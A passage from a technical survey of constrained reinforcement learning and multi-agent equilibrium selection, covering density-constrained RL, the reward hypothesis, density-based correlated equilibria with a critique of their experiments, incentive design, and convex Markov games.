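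Combining a Lagrange multiplier with a squared penalty gives a unique solution that meets the constraint exactly. If the designer applies a multiplier of 1 to the gap g and also subtracts w × g², the agent maximises 0.947 − w × g², which has its only maximum at g = 0. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, which Szepesvári lists among the standard cures for oscillation.

Penalties of this kind depend on how often the agent visits each state overall, whereas an ordinary reward gives each action in each state a fixed value. An ordinary learner can still handle them in a series of rounds, each with a fixed reward. In each round, the algorithm sets every state's reward to the slope of the objective at the current occupancy, and the learner improves its policy for that reward. The same approach maximizes any concave objective, such as entropy.

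An agent trained from scratch on only the last reward in the series would have no reason to choose p = 0.553. With the squared penalty and w = 10, the slope at p = 0.553 lowers the reward for each step at L by 1 and raises it for each step at R by 1, so a step at either station is worth 2.

### Density-constrained reinforcement learning

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the pricing method to every state at once. They use the unscaled state occupancy, which they call the state density ρ(s), and look for the policy with the highest return that satisfies

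ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s) for every state s.

Each state gets two multipliers, σ₋(s) for its lower limit and σ₊(s) for its upper limit. The agent learns from the adjusted reward

r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s),

so the first multiplier is a bonus for visiting the state and the second is a charge. Both start at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the adjusted reward.
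2. The agent runs the policy for N episodes and adds up its visits. A visit at step j adds γʲ/N to the density of that state.
3. The algorithm raises σ₊(s) by α(ρ(s) − ρ_max(s)) and σ₋(s) by α(ρ_min(s) − ρ(s)), and resets any negative result to zero.
4. It stops if every state is within its limits and every non-zero multiplier belongs to a limit that the policy meets exactly. Otherwise it starts another round.

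When states are continuous, as with a vehicle's position, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the algorithm spreads each visit over nearby states. It keeps multipliers for a sample of states and interpolates between them.

Qin and colleagues prove that a policy that passes the stopping test is the best one within the limits. The two-station example shows that the test may never succeed. Always going to L fails because it breaks the limit, and always going to R fails because it leaves an allowance unused while its penalty weight is positive. If a learner returns one of these two policies in every round, the loop never ends.

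Their convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming strong convexity, meaning that the objective curves by at least some amount μ in every direction. If each round's policy is within ε of the best for that round, and α is at most μ, the multipliers end up within a constant times √(ε/μ) of their optimal values. The dual value, which the price updates minimise, ends up within a constant times ε/μ² of its optimum.

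Return is linear in occupancy, so Qin and colleagues suggest adding a curved term. In the two-station example, the designer could subtract 0.05 × (d(L)² + d(R)²) from the scaled return. The best d(L) then falls smoothly from 0.474 to 0 as the penalty on L rises from 1.95 to 2.05, and it equals 0.1 at a penalty of 2.027. The curved term removes the jump, but a standard learner cannot maximise it as an ordinary reward because it penalises totals. Reducing μ keeps the problem closer to the original but weakens the guarantee, since halving μ quadruples the bound on the dual value.

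### Tests on vehicles, vans and drones

The largest test simulates electric vehicles in Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations. At each junction the vehicle chooses a direction, and at a station it also chooses how long to charge. It loses points for the distance it travels and earns 10 points for reaching its goal. One constraint limits the density of low-battery states, and another limits the density of vehicles at each station. These constraints conflict, because longer charging makes low batteries less common but stations more crowded.

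Qin and colleagues compared their density-based method with three constrained learners, RCPO, CPO and PCPO, over ten trials. The vehicles kept enough energy under all four methods. At the 16 busiest stations, the density-based method stayed within the caps while the others exceeded some, and it also earned the highest reward. Qin and colleagues converted the density limits into cost limits to run the other methods, but they do not explain whether each station had its own limit. If one limit covered all the stations together, the other methods could have met it while crowding a few. The density comes from 2,000 separate episodes with one vehicle each, so the vehicles never meet and the simulation has no queues.

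In a second test, a drone sprays pesticide on a field with five regions, each with its own minimum and maximum dose. The drone releases the same amount at every step, so it controls the dose through its speed and route. Over ten trials, the density-based method treated the largest share of the field correctly and finished in the fewest steps. But with two other sets of doses, RCPO kept to the limits about as well, though it was slower. The two methods performed about equally on a Mars rover task with a single dangerous area.

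In a third test, Qin and colleagues applied the penalty updates to a problem with many limits, in which delivery vans must visit each of 10, 20 or 100 service points often enough while driving as little as possible. They compared the updates with a search that tries random reward adjustments and concentrates on the most promising ones. With 10 points and the lowest visit requirement, the updates took 1.4 seconds and the search took 164. With 100 points and the highest requirement, the updates took 154 seconds, while the search found no solution within its ten-minute limit. In five of the six cases that both methods solved, the updates also found the shorter route.

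Qin and colleagues write that cost-based methods cannot solve the general problem because every state would need its own cost, value function and limit, which is impractical for many states and impossible for a continuum. With finitely many states, however, each density limit is an ordinary cost limit on one state, so the difference is in how many costs are needed, such as 137 for the 137 stations. A Lagrangian method also doesn't need a separate value function for each cost. It can train on a single adjusted reward and estimate all the costs by counting visits, which is what the density-based method does when there are finitely many states.

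Ordinary cost limits have also been described as a special case of density constraints. This is true if density constraints include any linear constraint on density, but not if they are only separate limits for each state. For example, no set of separate limits can express a cap on the total time spent in a group of undesired states. With finitely many states, the constrained MDP is therefore the more general framework. With a continuum of states, the density-based method does add something, although it has to work with a finite sample.

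### Can every goal be written as a reward?

The failure of fixed penalties is relevant to the dispute over the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. This is the hypothesis that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They asked whether a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can make all the policies in a chosen set optimal and all other deterministic policies worse.

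Sometimes no reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so using the same action twice is optimal too. For the same reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward when one exists. It computes the occupancy of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from it in one action, then solves a linear program for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others. In tests on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward.

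*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) overstates the result by saying that every finite environment has such a task. The two-station example is a counterexample because it has two deterministic policies, and there is a reward that favours only the first, one that favours only the second, and one that favours both equally.

Abel and colleagues leave out randomised policies, which occupancy limits tend to require. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes them and proves that, for any Markov reward, a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from a fixed set of best actions in each state, with any probabilities. No Markov reward can therefore make p = 0.211 the only optimum. A reward can single out a deterministic policy by deducting a point for every other action, but the designer has to know the policy first. Szepesvári shows that when there are limits on costs,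 even checking whether any deterministic policy can meet them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Szepesvári concludes from results like these that constrained MDPs are genuinely different from MDPs and that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. Szepesvári still thinks it makes sense to study the single-reward problem first, because methods for it can handle constraints once they are combined with a way to adjust the penalty weights.

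*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when the hypothesis holds. It defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. It then proves that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, and a version of the proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Four of the axioms are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth says that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

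Occupancy limits conflict with the axiom of independence. The axiom requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some C is better than the same coin toss between B and C. Let A be "always go to R" and B be "always go to L". Under the rule d(L) ≤ 0.1, A is better because B breaks the limit. Let C also be A, and let the coin land on C 90% of the time. The toss between A and C always gives A, with a return of 4.74. The toss between B and C has a return of 5.68 and d(L) = 0.047, which is within the limit, so it is the better toss, contrary to the axiom.

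Someone who accepts the axiom can reply that the limit is an odd goal, because whether a visit to L is acceptable then depends on what the agent would have done in runs that never happened. This reply is convincing for a single robot that runs once. It is weaker for a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, where the average over runs is roughly the share of real vehicles at a charging station, which a designer can reasonably care about.

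Enlarging the state can also make the hypothesis hold. Szepesvári's claim that constrained MDPs cannot be rewritten as MDPs applies only if the states and actions stay the same. If the state records the direction of the last move, a penalty for each turn is enough to keep an agent moving in one direction. For the stations, the state could record how much is left of a budget of one discounted visit to L, and the reward could include a heavy penalty for exceeding it. An agent that goes to L at steps 1, 23 and 43, and then a few more times much later, uses almost exactly the whole budget. Its return is 6.74, the same as under the constraint, and it never has to randomise. However, the budget limits every run, while the constraint limits only the average, and the planner has to keep track of many more states.

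Some recent work rejects scalar reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a single number can combine several biological drives, but argues that drives work like limits because an animal dies if its temperature or energy leaves a safe range. Its example, gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk, supports the argument if the budget caps the probability of death. If the aim is just to stay alive, a large penalty for death would be enough, provided the state records the animal's reserves. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing reward with explicit goals and constraints, partly because maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret.

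*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic MDPs, which rank several rewards in strict order of priority. Strict priority differs from a limit because, if avoiding L comes first, the agent never goes there, even though the designer was willing to allow up to 0.1.

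## How can an equilibrium be chosen by the states it visits?

A designer who controls every action can choose any valid occupancy table. In a Markov game, however, a player who could earn more by acting differently may ignore the designer's policy. The policy must therefore be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to depart from it. Many games have several equilibria, which can lead players to very different states.

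Suppose the two robots that share a charger now each decide whether to go or wait. If exactly one goes, it charges for a step and gains 2 points. If both go, they jam in the corridor for a step and lose 2 points each. If both wait, nothing happens for a step. In every case both are home again one step later, so the four outcomes together take up 0.474 of the discounted time, as the two stations did. The table gives robot 1's points, then robot 2's.

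| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | −2, −2 | 2, 0 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which no player gains by changing only their own. With stationary policies, this game has three equilibria. Robot 1 can do all the charging, robot 2 can do all the charging, or each robot can go half the time at random. In the random equilibrium, going earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, so on average it is no better than waiting. The robots also jam on a quarter of their trips.

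In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a shared source draws a joint action and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, the source can toss a coin on each trip to decide which robot charges. The robot told to go earns 2 points by obeying, because the other waits, and would earn 0 by staying home. The robot told to wait would lose 2 points by going, because the other is also going. Each robot earns 1 point per trip on average, compared with 0 in the random Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the source draws each player's action separately.

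In this game, a robot told to go gains 2 points if the other waits and loses 2 if the other goes, so in equilibrium the other must be at least as likely to wait as to go. When a robot is told to wait, the other must be at least as likely to go as to wait. Together, these conditions require "robot 1 charges" and "robot 2 charges" each to be at least as probable as a jam and at least as probable as both waiting. Many joint policies qualify, with robot 1 charging for anywhere from 0 to 0.474 of the discounted time and jams taking up anywhere from 0 to 0.158.

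### Choosing by returns

Learning rules that reduce each player's regret to zero lead to an approximate correlated equilibrium, but do not determine which one. In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) call this the selection gap. Their neural-network method looks for the equilibrium with the highest total return. It gives each player a Lagrange multiplier, which rises whenever that player's estimated gain from switching actions exceeds a tolerance.

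In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) compare this choice with choosing the equilibrium that has the smallest difference between the players' returns. In their example, three cars meet at a crossroads, and car 2's path crosses the other two cars' paths. A car that gets through safely earns 5, a car that yields loses 5, and each loses 10 if all three yield. The penalty for a crash is 100 or 1,000. The equilibrium with the highest total has car 2 yield, which gives returns of 5, −5 and 5. The fairest correlated equilibrium uses a coin toss to choose between that outcome and letting car 2 through alone, so every car averages 0. The fairest Nash equilibrium gives about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3. Those returns are nearly equal, but every car does worse than when car 2 always yields, so this is another case of levelling down.

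Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, because in a one-shot game their conditions are linear in the joint probabilities. With ten players and two actions each, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in 1.2 seconds, while their search for the corresponding Nash equilibrium timed out after 30 minutes.

Selecting equilibria by their returns can't distinguish those that earn the same amount but visit different states. In the charger example, the total return is as high as possible whenever exactly one robot goes on each trip, whether robot 1 always charges, robot 2 always charges, or they share.

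### Density-based correlated equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues select by visits instead. They keep the equilibrium conditions as constraints and minimise a visit error φ, which measures how far the joint policy is from the designer's requirement. A policy that does this is a density-based correlated equilibrium. With ρ(s) for the unscaled state occupancy, the three errors are:

- Safety: φ = Σ ρ(s), summed over a set S* of undesired states.
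- Frequency: φ = | Σ ρ(s) − c |, summed over a set S* whose target is c.
- Fairness: φ = | Σ ρ(s) over S₁ − Σ ρ(s) over S₂ |, for two sets S₁ and S₂ that should receive equal time.

The definition allows any function of the state occupancies, so a designer can add or weight these errors. The error reflects only the designer's wishes. If players have their own preferences or limits on which states are visited, the game needs a different kind of equilibrium.

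Zhang and colleagues argue that penalties and limits both interfere with the set of equilibria. Suppose the designer wants less wear on the charger and computes a policy after subtracting 3 points from a robot's reward for each step it charges. Charging then appears to be worth −1, so both robots wait. Under the real rewards, either robot would earn 2 by charging while the other waits, so the computed policy is an equilibrium of the penalized game but not of the real one.

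A limit on the time spent in a state does not change the rewards, but it may rule out every equilibrium. Each robot must be at least as likely to charge as the robots are to jam, and at least as likely to charge as both are to wait, so one of them charges on at least half of all trips. Charging therefore takes at least 0.237 of the discounted time in every stationary equilibrium. No stationary equilibrium satisfies a limit of 0.2, but minimising the visit error still selects the one in which charging takes 0.237 of the time.

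The designer doesn't have to guess a feasible limit, but the selected equilibrium isn't guaranteed to keep visits below any particular level. If every equilibrium visits a dangerous state half the time, the selected one does too. The smallest error still shows whether any equilibrium can meet the designer's limit. If one can, the designer can impose that limit and choose the equilibrium with the highest total return among those that meet it.

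Equilibria can also tie on fairness error. The coin toss and the random Nash equilibrium both have an error of zero because they give the robots equal charging time, even though the random Nash equilibrium produces a jam on a quarter of trips and the coin toss never does. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice among tied equilibria to future work.

### From equilibrium conditions to a linear program

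In a Markov game, the players' actions also affect the future. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be player i's expected return if the players take joint action a in state s and follow the joint policy from then on. Suppose the source tells player i to take action aᵢ, and the player considers bᵢ instead. Write a₋ᵢ for the other players' actions. Obeying is at least as good if

Σ x(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Qᵢ(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

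where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ. The original condition uses the probabilities of the others' actions given the recommendation aᵢ. Multiplying those probabilities by the occupancy of that recommendation gives x, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. It is enough to check one-step deviations, since if no single departure pays in any state, no sequence of departures pays either.

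The visit error, the flow constraints and the equilibrium conditions now all use the same table x. The problem is still not linear, because Q depends on the policy and therefore on x. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by alternating between two problems that are each manageable:

1. Treat the current Q as fixed and solve the linear program: minimise the visit error subject to the flow constraints and the equilibrium conditions.
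2. Divide each entry of the table by its state total to get a joint policy.
3. Run this policy and update Q after every step by moving Qᵢ(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards rᵢ + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Qᵢ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over joint actions a′.
4. When Q has settled, go back to step 1.

With Q fixed, each state is a one-shot game. Every such game has a correlated equilibrium, so the program in step 1 always has a solution.

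### Three test games

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small games.

In Fair Gamble, two gamblers each pick a number from 0 to 2, and how the numbers compare determines which of three games they play. In game 1, neither gambler wins any points. In games 2 and 3, a randomly chosen gambler wins 0.5 or 1 point from the other.

In Hunters, three villagers choose between hunting and guarding. Hunting from the village earns the hunter 1 and the others 0.1, while guarding earns everyone 0.5. A hunter who stays outside earns 0.5, and the others lose 0.5. If at most one villager is guarding, the villagers lose 3 points.

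In Collect and Explore, three agents in a forest share one reward. Each agent that collects food nearby adds 0.3, and an agent that explores adds 1. Only one agent can explore at a time. If several try, one is chosen at random and the others contribute nothing.

| Game | Safety rule | Frequency rule | Fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble | Avoid game 3 | Play game 3 for 10% of the time | Play games 1 and 2 equally often |
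| Hunters | Keep at least two hunters in the village | Have at most one hunter guarding for 10% of the time | Hunter 1 hunts as often as hunters 2 and 3 together |
| Collect and Explore | Agent 1 never goes out | Agent 1 goes out 10% of the time | Agent 1 explores as often as agents 2 and 3 together |

The fairness rule in Hunters does not treat the hunters equally. The error is 20 percentage points if each hunter hunts 20% of the time, but zero if hunters 1 and 2 each hunt 40% of the time and hunter 3 never hunts. The rule in Collect and Explore has the same problem. Limiting the gap between the largest and smallest shares would avoid it.

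For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used correlated Q-learning, which also solves for an equilibrium at each state and then updates Q. They used the version that picks the equilibrium with the highest total return. They combined it with a limit on the visit error, either tight (0.05) or looser (5 or 25), and, for the safety rules, with a fixed penalty on undesired states.

### What the tests found

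The discount factor was 0.99, so the unscaled occupancies sum to 100, and a visit error of 10 is 10% of the agents' discounted time. Flow error is the largest violation of a flow constraint. The main results average three runs of 250 iterations each. The density-based method had the smallest deviation gain in seven of the nine tasks and the smallest flow error also in seven. It minimises visit error, but had the smallest visit error in only two tasks.

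An appendix reports 20 runs of each method. The table compares the density-based method (first number in each pair) with the tight limit.

| Task | Visit error | Deviation gain | Flow error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble, safety | 8.05, 5.69 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.19, 11.25 |
| Fair Gamble, frequency | 9.63, 5.68 | 0.07, 0.34 | 0.42, 13.47 |
| Fair Gamble, fairness | 23.47, 3.07 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.46, 10.84 |
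| Hunters, safety | 11.49, 1.20 | 0.03, 4.33 | 0.01, 0.04 |
| Hunters, frequency | 7.69, 2.59 | 0.07, 0.91 | 0.00, 0.02 |
| Hunters, fairness | 2.76, 1.30 | 0.14, 1.69 | 0.90, 0.00 |
| Collect and Explore, safety | 2.23, 0.48 | 0.22, 3.49 | 0.00, 0.05 |
| Collect and Explore, frequency | 11.35, 1.30 | 0.03, 0.26 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Collect and Explore, fairness | 4.27, 0.07 | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.00 |

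The tight limit had the smaller mean visit error in all nine tasks, including the two in which the density-based method had done better over three runs. The density-based method had the smaller deviation gain in eight of the nine. In Hunters under the safety rule, for example, the tight limit cut undesired time from about 11% to about 1%, but its policy was far from an equilibrium, so the hunters would have had good reason to deviate from it.

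The visit errors for the tight limit in Fair Gamble are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues calculate the visit error from the table x, not by running the policy. The table should sum to 100 but has flow errors above 10, so x is not the occupancy measure of any policy, and its visit error does not describe what the gamblers would do. The tight limit also exceeded 0.05 on average in every task, so the optimiser often returned tables that broke its own constraints.

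Fair Gamble is also a poor test of whether a method finds equilibria. The games are fair whatever the gamblers choose, so every joint policy is an equilibrium and the true deviation gain is always zero. The gains in the table must come from noise in the estimates of Q. A policy that plays games 1 and 2 equally often is an equilibrium with no visit error, but the density-based method's mean error under that rule was 23.47, probably because noisy estimates made good policies seem unfavourable to one of the gamblers. The linear program already needs the transition probabilities, so if the rewards are known, the algorithm could solve linear equations to calculate Q exactly instead of sampling.

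Equilibria with almost no visit error also exist for all three rules in Collect and Explore. The team earns 1.6 per step with one explorer and two collectors, 1.3 if two agents try to explore, 1 if all three do, and 0.9 if none does. The team earns the same whoever explores, so a shared source can name the explorer with any probabilities, and no agent gains by disobeying. Never naming agent 1 satisfies the safety rule, naming it 10% of the time satisfies the frequency rule, and naming it half the time satisfies the fairness rule. The density-based method's mean errors were 2.23 for safety, 11.35 for frequency and 4.27 for fairness. Under the frequency rule, it did worse on average than a policy in which agent 1 never goes out, which has an error of 10.

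Errors varied widely between runs. Under the fairness rule in Collect and Explore, the standard deviation was 8.39, twice the mean. Since errors cannot be negative, most runs must have done better than average and a few much worse.

The deviation gain can be small even if a player has a strong reason to disobey in a rarely visited state. It is the largest value of the sum in the equilibrium condition, which weights each gain by the occupancy of the recommendation. For example, a gain of 5 points after a recommendation with an occupancy of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the sum.

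### When the algorithm converges

Zhang and colleagues prove that Q converges to the values of a density-based correlated equilibrium, but they make the strong assumption that in every round and every state, the policy from the linear program gives every player the highest value that any policy could give it under the current Q. At the charger, each robot does best if it always charges. No policy gives both robots their best value, so the theorem does not cover even this game. It covers only games in which the players' interests never conflict and the policy with the smallest visit error is also best for everyone.

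Related algorithms have similar gaps between theory and practice. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves convergence for certain variants in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in common-interest games. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) proves convergence under restrictions on the one-shot games that arise during learning. Both of its grid games broke these restrictions, but learning still converged consistently in one. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that their algorithm stabilized in tests without the assumption.

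However, an algorithm can settle on an equilibrium that does not minimise the visit error. Suppose two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1 and the game continues. Otherwise it ends, and they earn nothing afterwards. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, a player who cooperates against a defector loses 1, and two defectors earn 0. At γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 10 to each player, so it is an equilibrium, and so is defecting at once. If the undesired state is the one where the game is over, cooperation never reaches it, while defection gives it a scaled occupancy of 0.9.

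If the algorithm starts with every Q equal to zero, no player appears to gain by disobeying, so the linear program picks cooperation, and the updated values support the same choice. If Q starts with the immediate rewards instead, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the program must pick defection. The game then appears to have no future value, and the program picks defection again in every later round. The algorithm converges, but to the equilibrium with the larger visit error. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the starting values in their description of the algorithm.

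*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) describes the same trap in a game of this kind. Its method avoids the trap by keeping, for each state, a set of value combinations that the players might achieve. The set starts large enough to contain every possibility, and each round removes only combinations that no equilibrium could support, so the method can't discard cooperation by mistake.

No algorithm is likely to find stationary equilibria efficiently in every game. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding an approximate one is PPAD-hard, even with two players and γ = 1/2. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The result holds even for coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker kind in which a player must decide whether to follow all recommendations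 or ignore them all before seeing any. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard when only one player's actions affect the next state.

Giving up stationarity makes the problem easier. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), players can learn coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time if the policy may change from step to step. Farina and colleagues point out that in games with a single controller, the occupancy measure depends only on the controller's policy. The controller can therefore learn by adjusting its occupancy measure while the others adjust their policies. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which one random draw at the start fixes everyone's policy for the whole run. These methods do not necessarily find an equilibrium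 with few undesired visits.

### Equilibria that use memory

Gan and Majumdar study how a coordinator can choose the correlated equilibrium that maximises its own reward. The safety rule is a special case, with a reward of −1 in each undesired state. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get close to the best stationary equilibrium, even if players may gain a little by disobeying. Their proof allows other coordinator rewards too, so it does not by itself show that the safety rule is equally hard.

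Policies that depend on the history can be both better for the coordinator and easier to compute. In the charger example, no stationary equilibrium could bring the share of time spent charging below 0.237. Suppose the source sends robot 1 with probability 0.2 on each trip, sends robot 2 with probability 0.2, and otherwise signals both to wait. If a robot ever goes without permission, the other gets every charge from then on. When one robot is told to wait, the other is also waiting with probability 3/4, so going would earn 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point now and nothing later. Obeying earns nothing now but an average of 0.4 points on each later trip, which is worth 0.4 × 0.81/0.19 = 1.7 points today. Both robots therefore obey, and charging takes 0.4 × 0.474 = 0.19 of the time, which meets the limit of 0.2.

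Gan and Majumdar's algorithm finds history-dependent equilibria whose value to the coordinator is within ε of the best and in which players can gain up to δ by disobeying. For a fixed number of players n, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/(εδ(1−γ))ⁿ⁺¹. With three players, ε = δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10¹⁶, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest for games like those of Zhang and colleagues.

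### Threats in states that nobody visits

The equilibrium condition in terms of x is weaker than the original definition, which requires obedience to be worthwhile in every state, visited or not. If a state has zero occupancy, every term in the sum is zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour there. This affects safety rules in particular.

Suppose robot 1 can stay at home, which earns nothing, or take a short cut past robot 2. If robot 2 lets it pass, robot 1 gains 2 points. If robot 2 rams it, robot 1 loses 10 points and robot 2 loses one. The designer wants robot 1 to stay out. It does so under a policy in which robot 2 would ram it, so the short cut has zero occupancy and the condition there becomes 0 ≤ 0. But the threat is not credible, because if robot 1 did enter, robot 2 would do better to let it pass. Robot 1 therefore gains by entering, and the only real equilibrium includes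 the visits the designer wanted to avoid.

Minimising visits favours such policies because the states it leaves unvisited are the ones where threats go unchecked. The reported deviation gains would not show the problem either, because they use the same weights.

Farina and colleagues call an equilibrium perfect if its conditions hold from every state, and non-perfect if they hold only on average over the start distribution μ. They also note that the occupancy d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), so every state has positive occupancy if the run can start in any state. With a 1% chance of starting in the short cut and γ = 0.9, the occupancy there is at least 0.001, and the condition then rules out ramming. However, the visit error can no longer be zero, and an imprecise solver may still fail to enforce a condition with such a small weight. Another remedy is to keep the original start distribution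 and solve a separate one-shot game at each unvisited state.

### Changing the rewards instead

Some requirements conflict with every equilibrium. No equilibrium leaves the charger unused, even with memory, because a robot that always waits earns nothing and could earn 2 by going. To meet such a requirement, the designer has to change what the robots actually earn. If each robot receives 2.1 points whenever both wait, waiting is better than going whatever the other does, and the charger goes unused. The designer then gives out 4.2 points per trip.

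Equilibrium design takes a game as given and lets the designer add incentive payments, up to a budget per step. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies how to choose these payments. The designer's payoff is a long-run average of values attached to states, minus the payments. Before the payments are subtracted, it is a sum of long-run state occupancies weighted by those values.

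In their example, a robot has to deliver goods from t to m and can go through l or r. The designer gains 2 when the robot is at m and 1 when it is at l, and would like it to avoid r, which is under maintenance. The robot gets no reward anywhere, so every route is an equilibrium. In the worst one, it moves back and forth between t and r forever, and the designer gets 0. The designer can change this by giving the robot 1 point from its own total each time the robot reaches m from l. The robot then repeats the cycle t, l, m, and the designer gets (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step.

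The payment requires memory, because a fixed payment at m would also reward deliveries through r. A reward machine provides this memory. It has finitely many internal states, follows the game and sets each payment. With more internal states, the designer can pay less often. Paying after every second delivery raises the average to 5/6, and paying after every k deliveries gives 1 − 1/(3k). The average approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite machine is the best. The robot's payoff is also a long-run average, so delaying a payment does not reduce its value to the robot, as it would if the robot discounted the future.

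Najib and Perelli distinguish between improving the best equilibrium for the designer and improving the worst. Density-based selection does the first, because it assumes that the players follow the designer's recommendations. If they might settle on another equilibrium, the designer needs to improve the worst one. Suppose the designer wants robot 2 to do all the charging. This is already an equilibrium, but so is robot 1 doing all the charging. If the designer promises robot 2 a bonus of 2.1 points whenever the robots jam, going is better for robot 2 whatever robot 1 does, and robot 1's best response is to wait. The other stationary equilibria disappear, and since the robots never jam, the designer never has to give the bonus.

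Finding good payments is difficult in general. Najib and Perelli show that deciding whether a reward machine can raise the worst equilibrium by a given amount is NP-hard, and that deciding this for the best equilibrium is coNP-hard. Both results are for games with deterministic transitions and strategies.

The problem is easier if the game is zero-sum and the designer already knows which policy the players should follow. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change in rewards that makes a target policy the only Nash equilibrium. They solve a convex program with linear constraints and then randomly perturb the solution, which gives a change close to the smallest possible. A designer could use occupancy constraints to find the target policy, provided it meets the paper's conditions for becoming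 the unique equilibrium. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could use the same method.

A designer who can enforce rules can forbid actions instead of paying for better ones. Najib and Perelli see payments as a complement to bans, for cases where a ban can't be enforced, and give road pricing in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone as an example.

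## What if each player has visit preferences or limits of its own?

In density-based selection, only the designer cares which states the players visit, but players can have such preferences too. One robot's owner may want it to explore a building evenly, while another's may want it to stay out of crowded corridors. Each player's goal then depends on its own occupancy measure, which the other players also affect.

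### Convex Markov games

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of games in which each player maximises a utility that is concave in its own occupancy measure and may also depend on the other players' policies. Player i's occupancy measure, μᵢ(s,aᵢ), is the share of time in which the game is in state s and player i takes action aᵢ. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which utility is linear in occupancy. A player's utility can also include a bonus for entropy, a penalty for divergence from a human player's occupancy measure, or a penalty for visiting dangerous states.

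Once the other players have fixed their policies, they are part of player i's environment. Averaging over their actions gives the transition probabilities that player i faces:

Pᵢ(s′|s,aᵢ) = Σ P(s′|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s), summed over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ.

With these probabilities in the flow constraints, player i's problem is a convex program, like that of a single agent with a concave objective. But these constraints change whenever another player changes policy.

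The players' problems cannot be merged into one convex program, because the combinations of tables that independent players can produce do not form a convex set. In the charger game, for example, robot 1 can always go while robot 2 waits, or the reverse. In the average of these outcomes, each robot goes on half the trips and they never jam. But if the robots choose independently and each goes half the time, they jam on a quarter of the trips. To produce the average, they would need a shared source of recommendations, as in a correlated equilibrium.

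### Why an equilibrium still exists

The usual proof that Markov games have a Nash equilibrium uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's best responses to the others' policies to form a convex set. In a convex Markov game, a player's best occupancy tables form a convex set but its best policies may not, because the average of two tables does not usually correspond to the average of their policies.

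Gemp and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker property called contractibility. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving itself. Every convex set is contractible, and the set of best policies remains contractible even though converting tables to policies can make it non-convex. Gérard Debreu's more general fixed-point theorem, published in 1952, needs only this property. Every convex Markov game therefore has an equilibrium in which each player uses one stationary policy, possibly with random actions.

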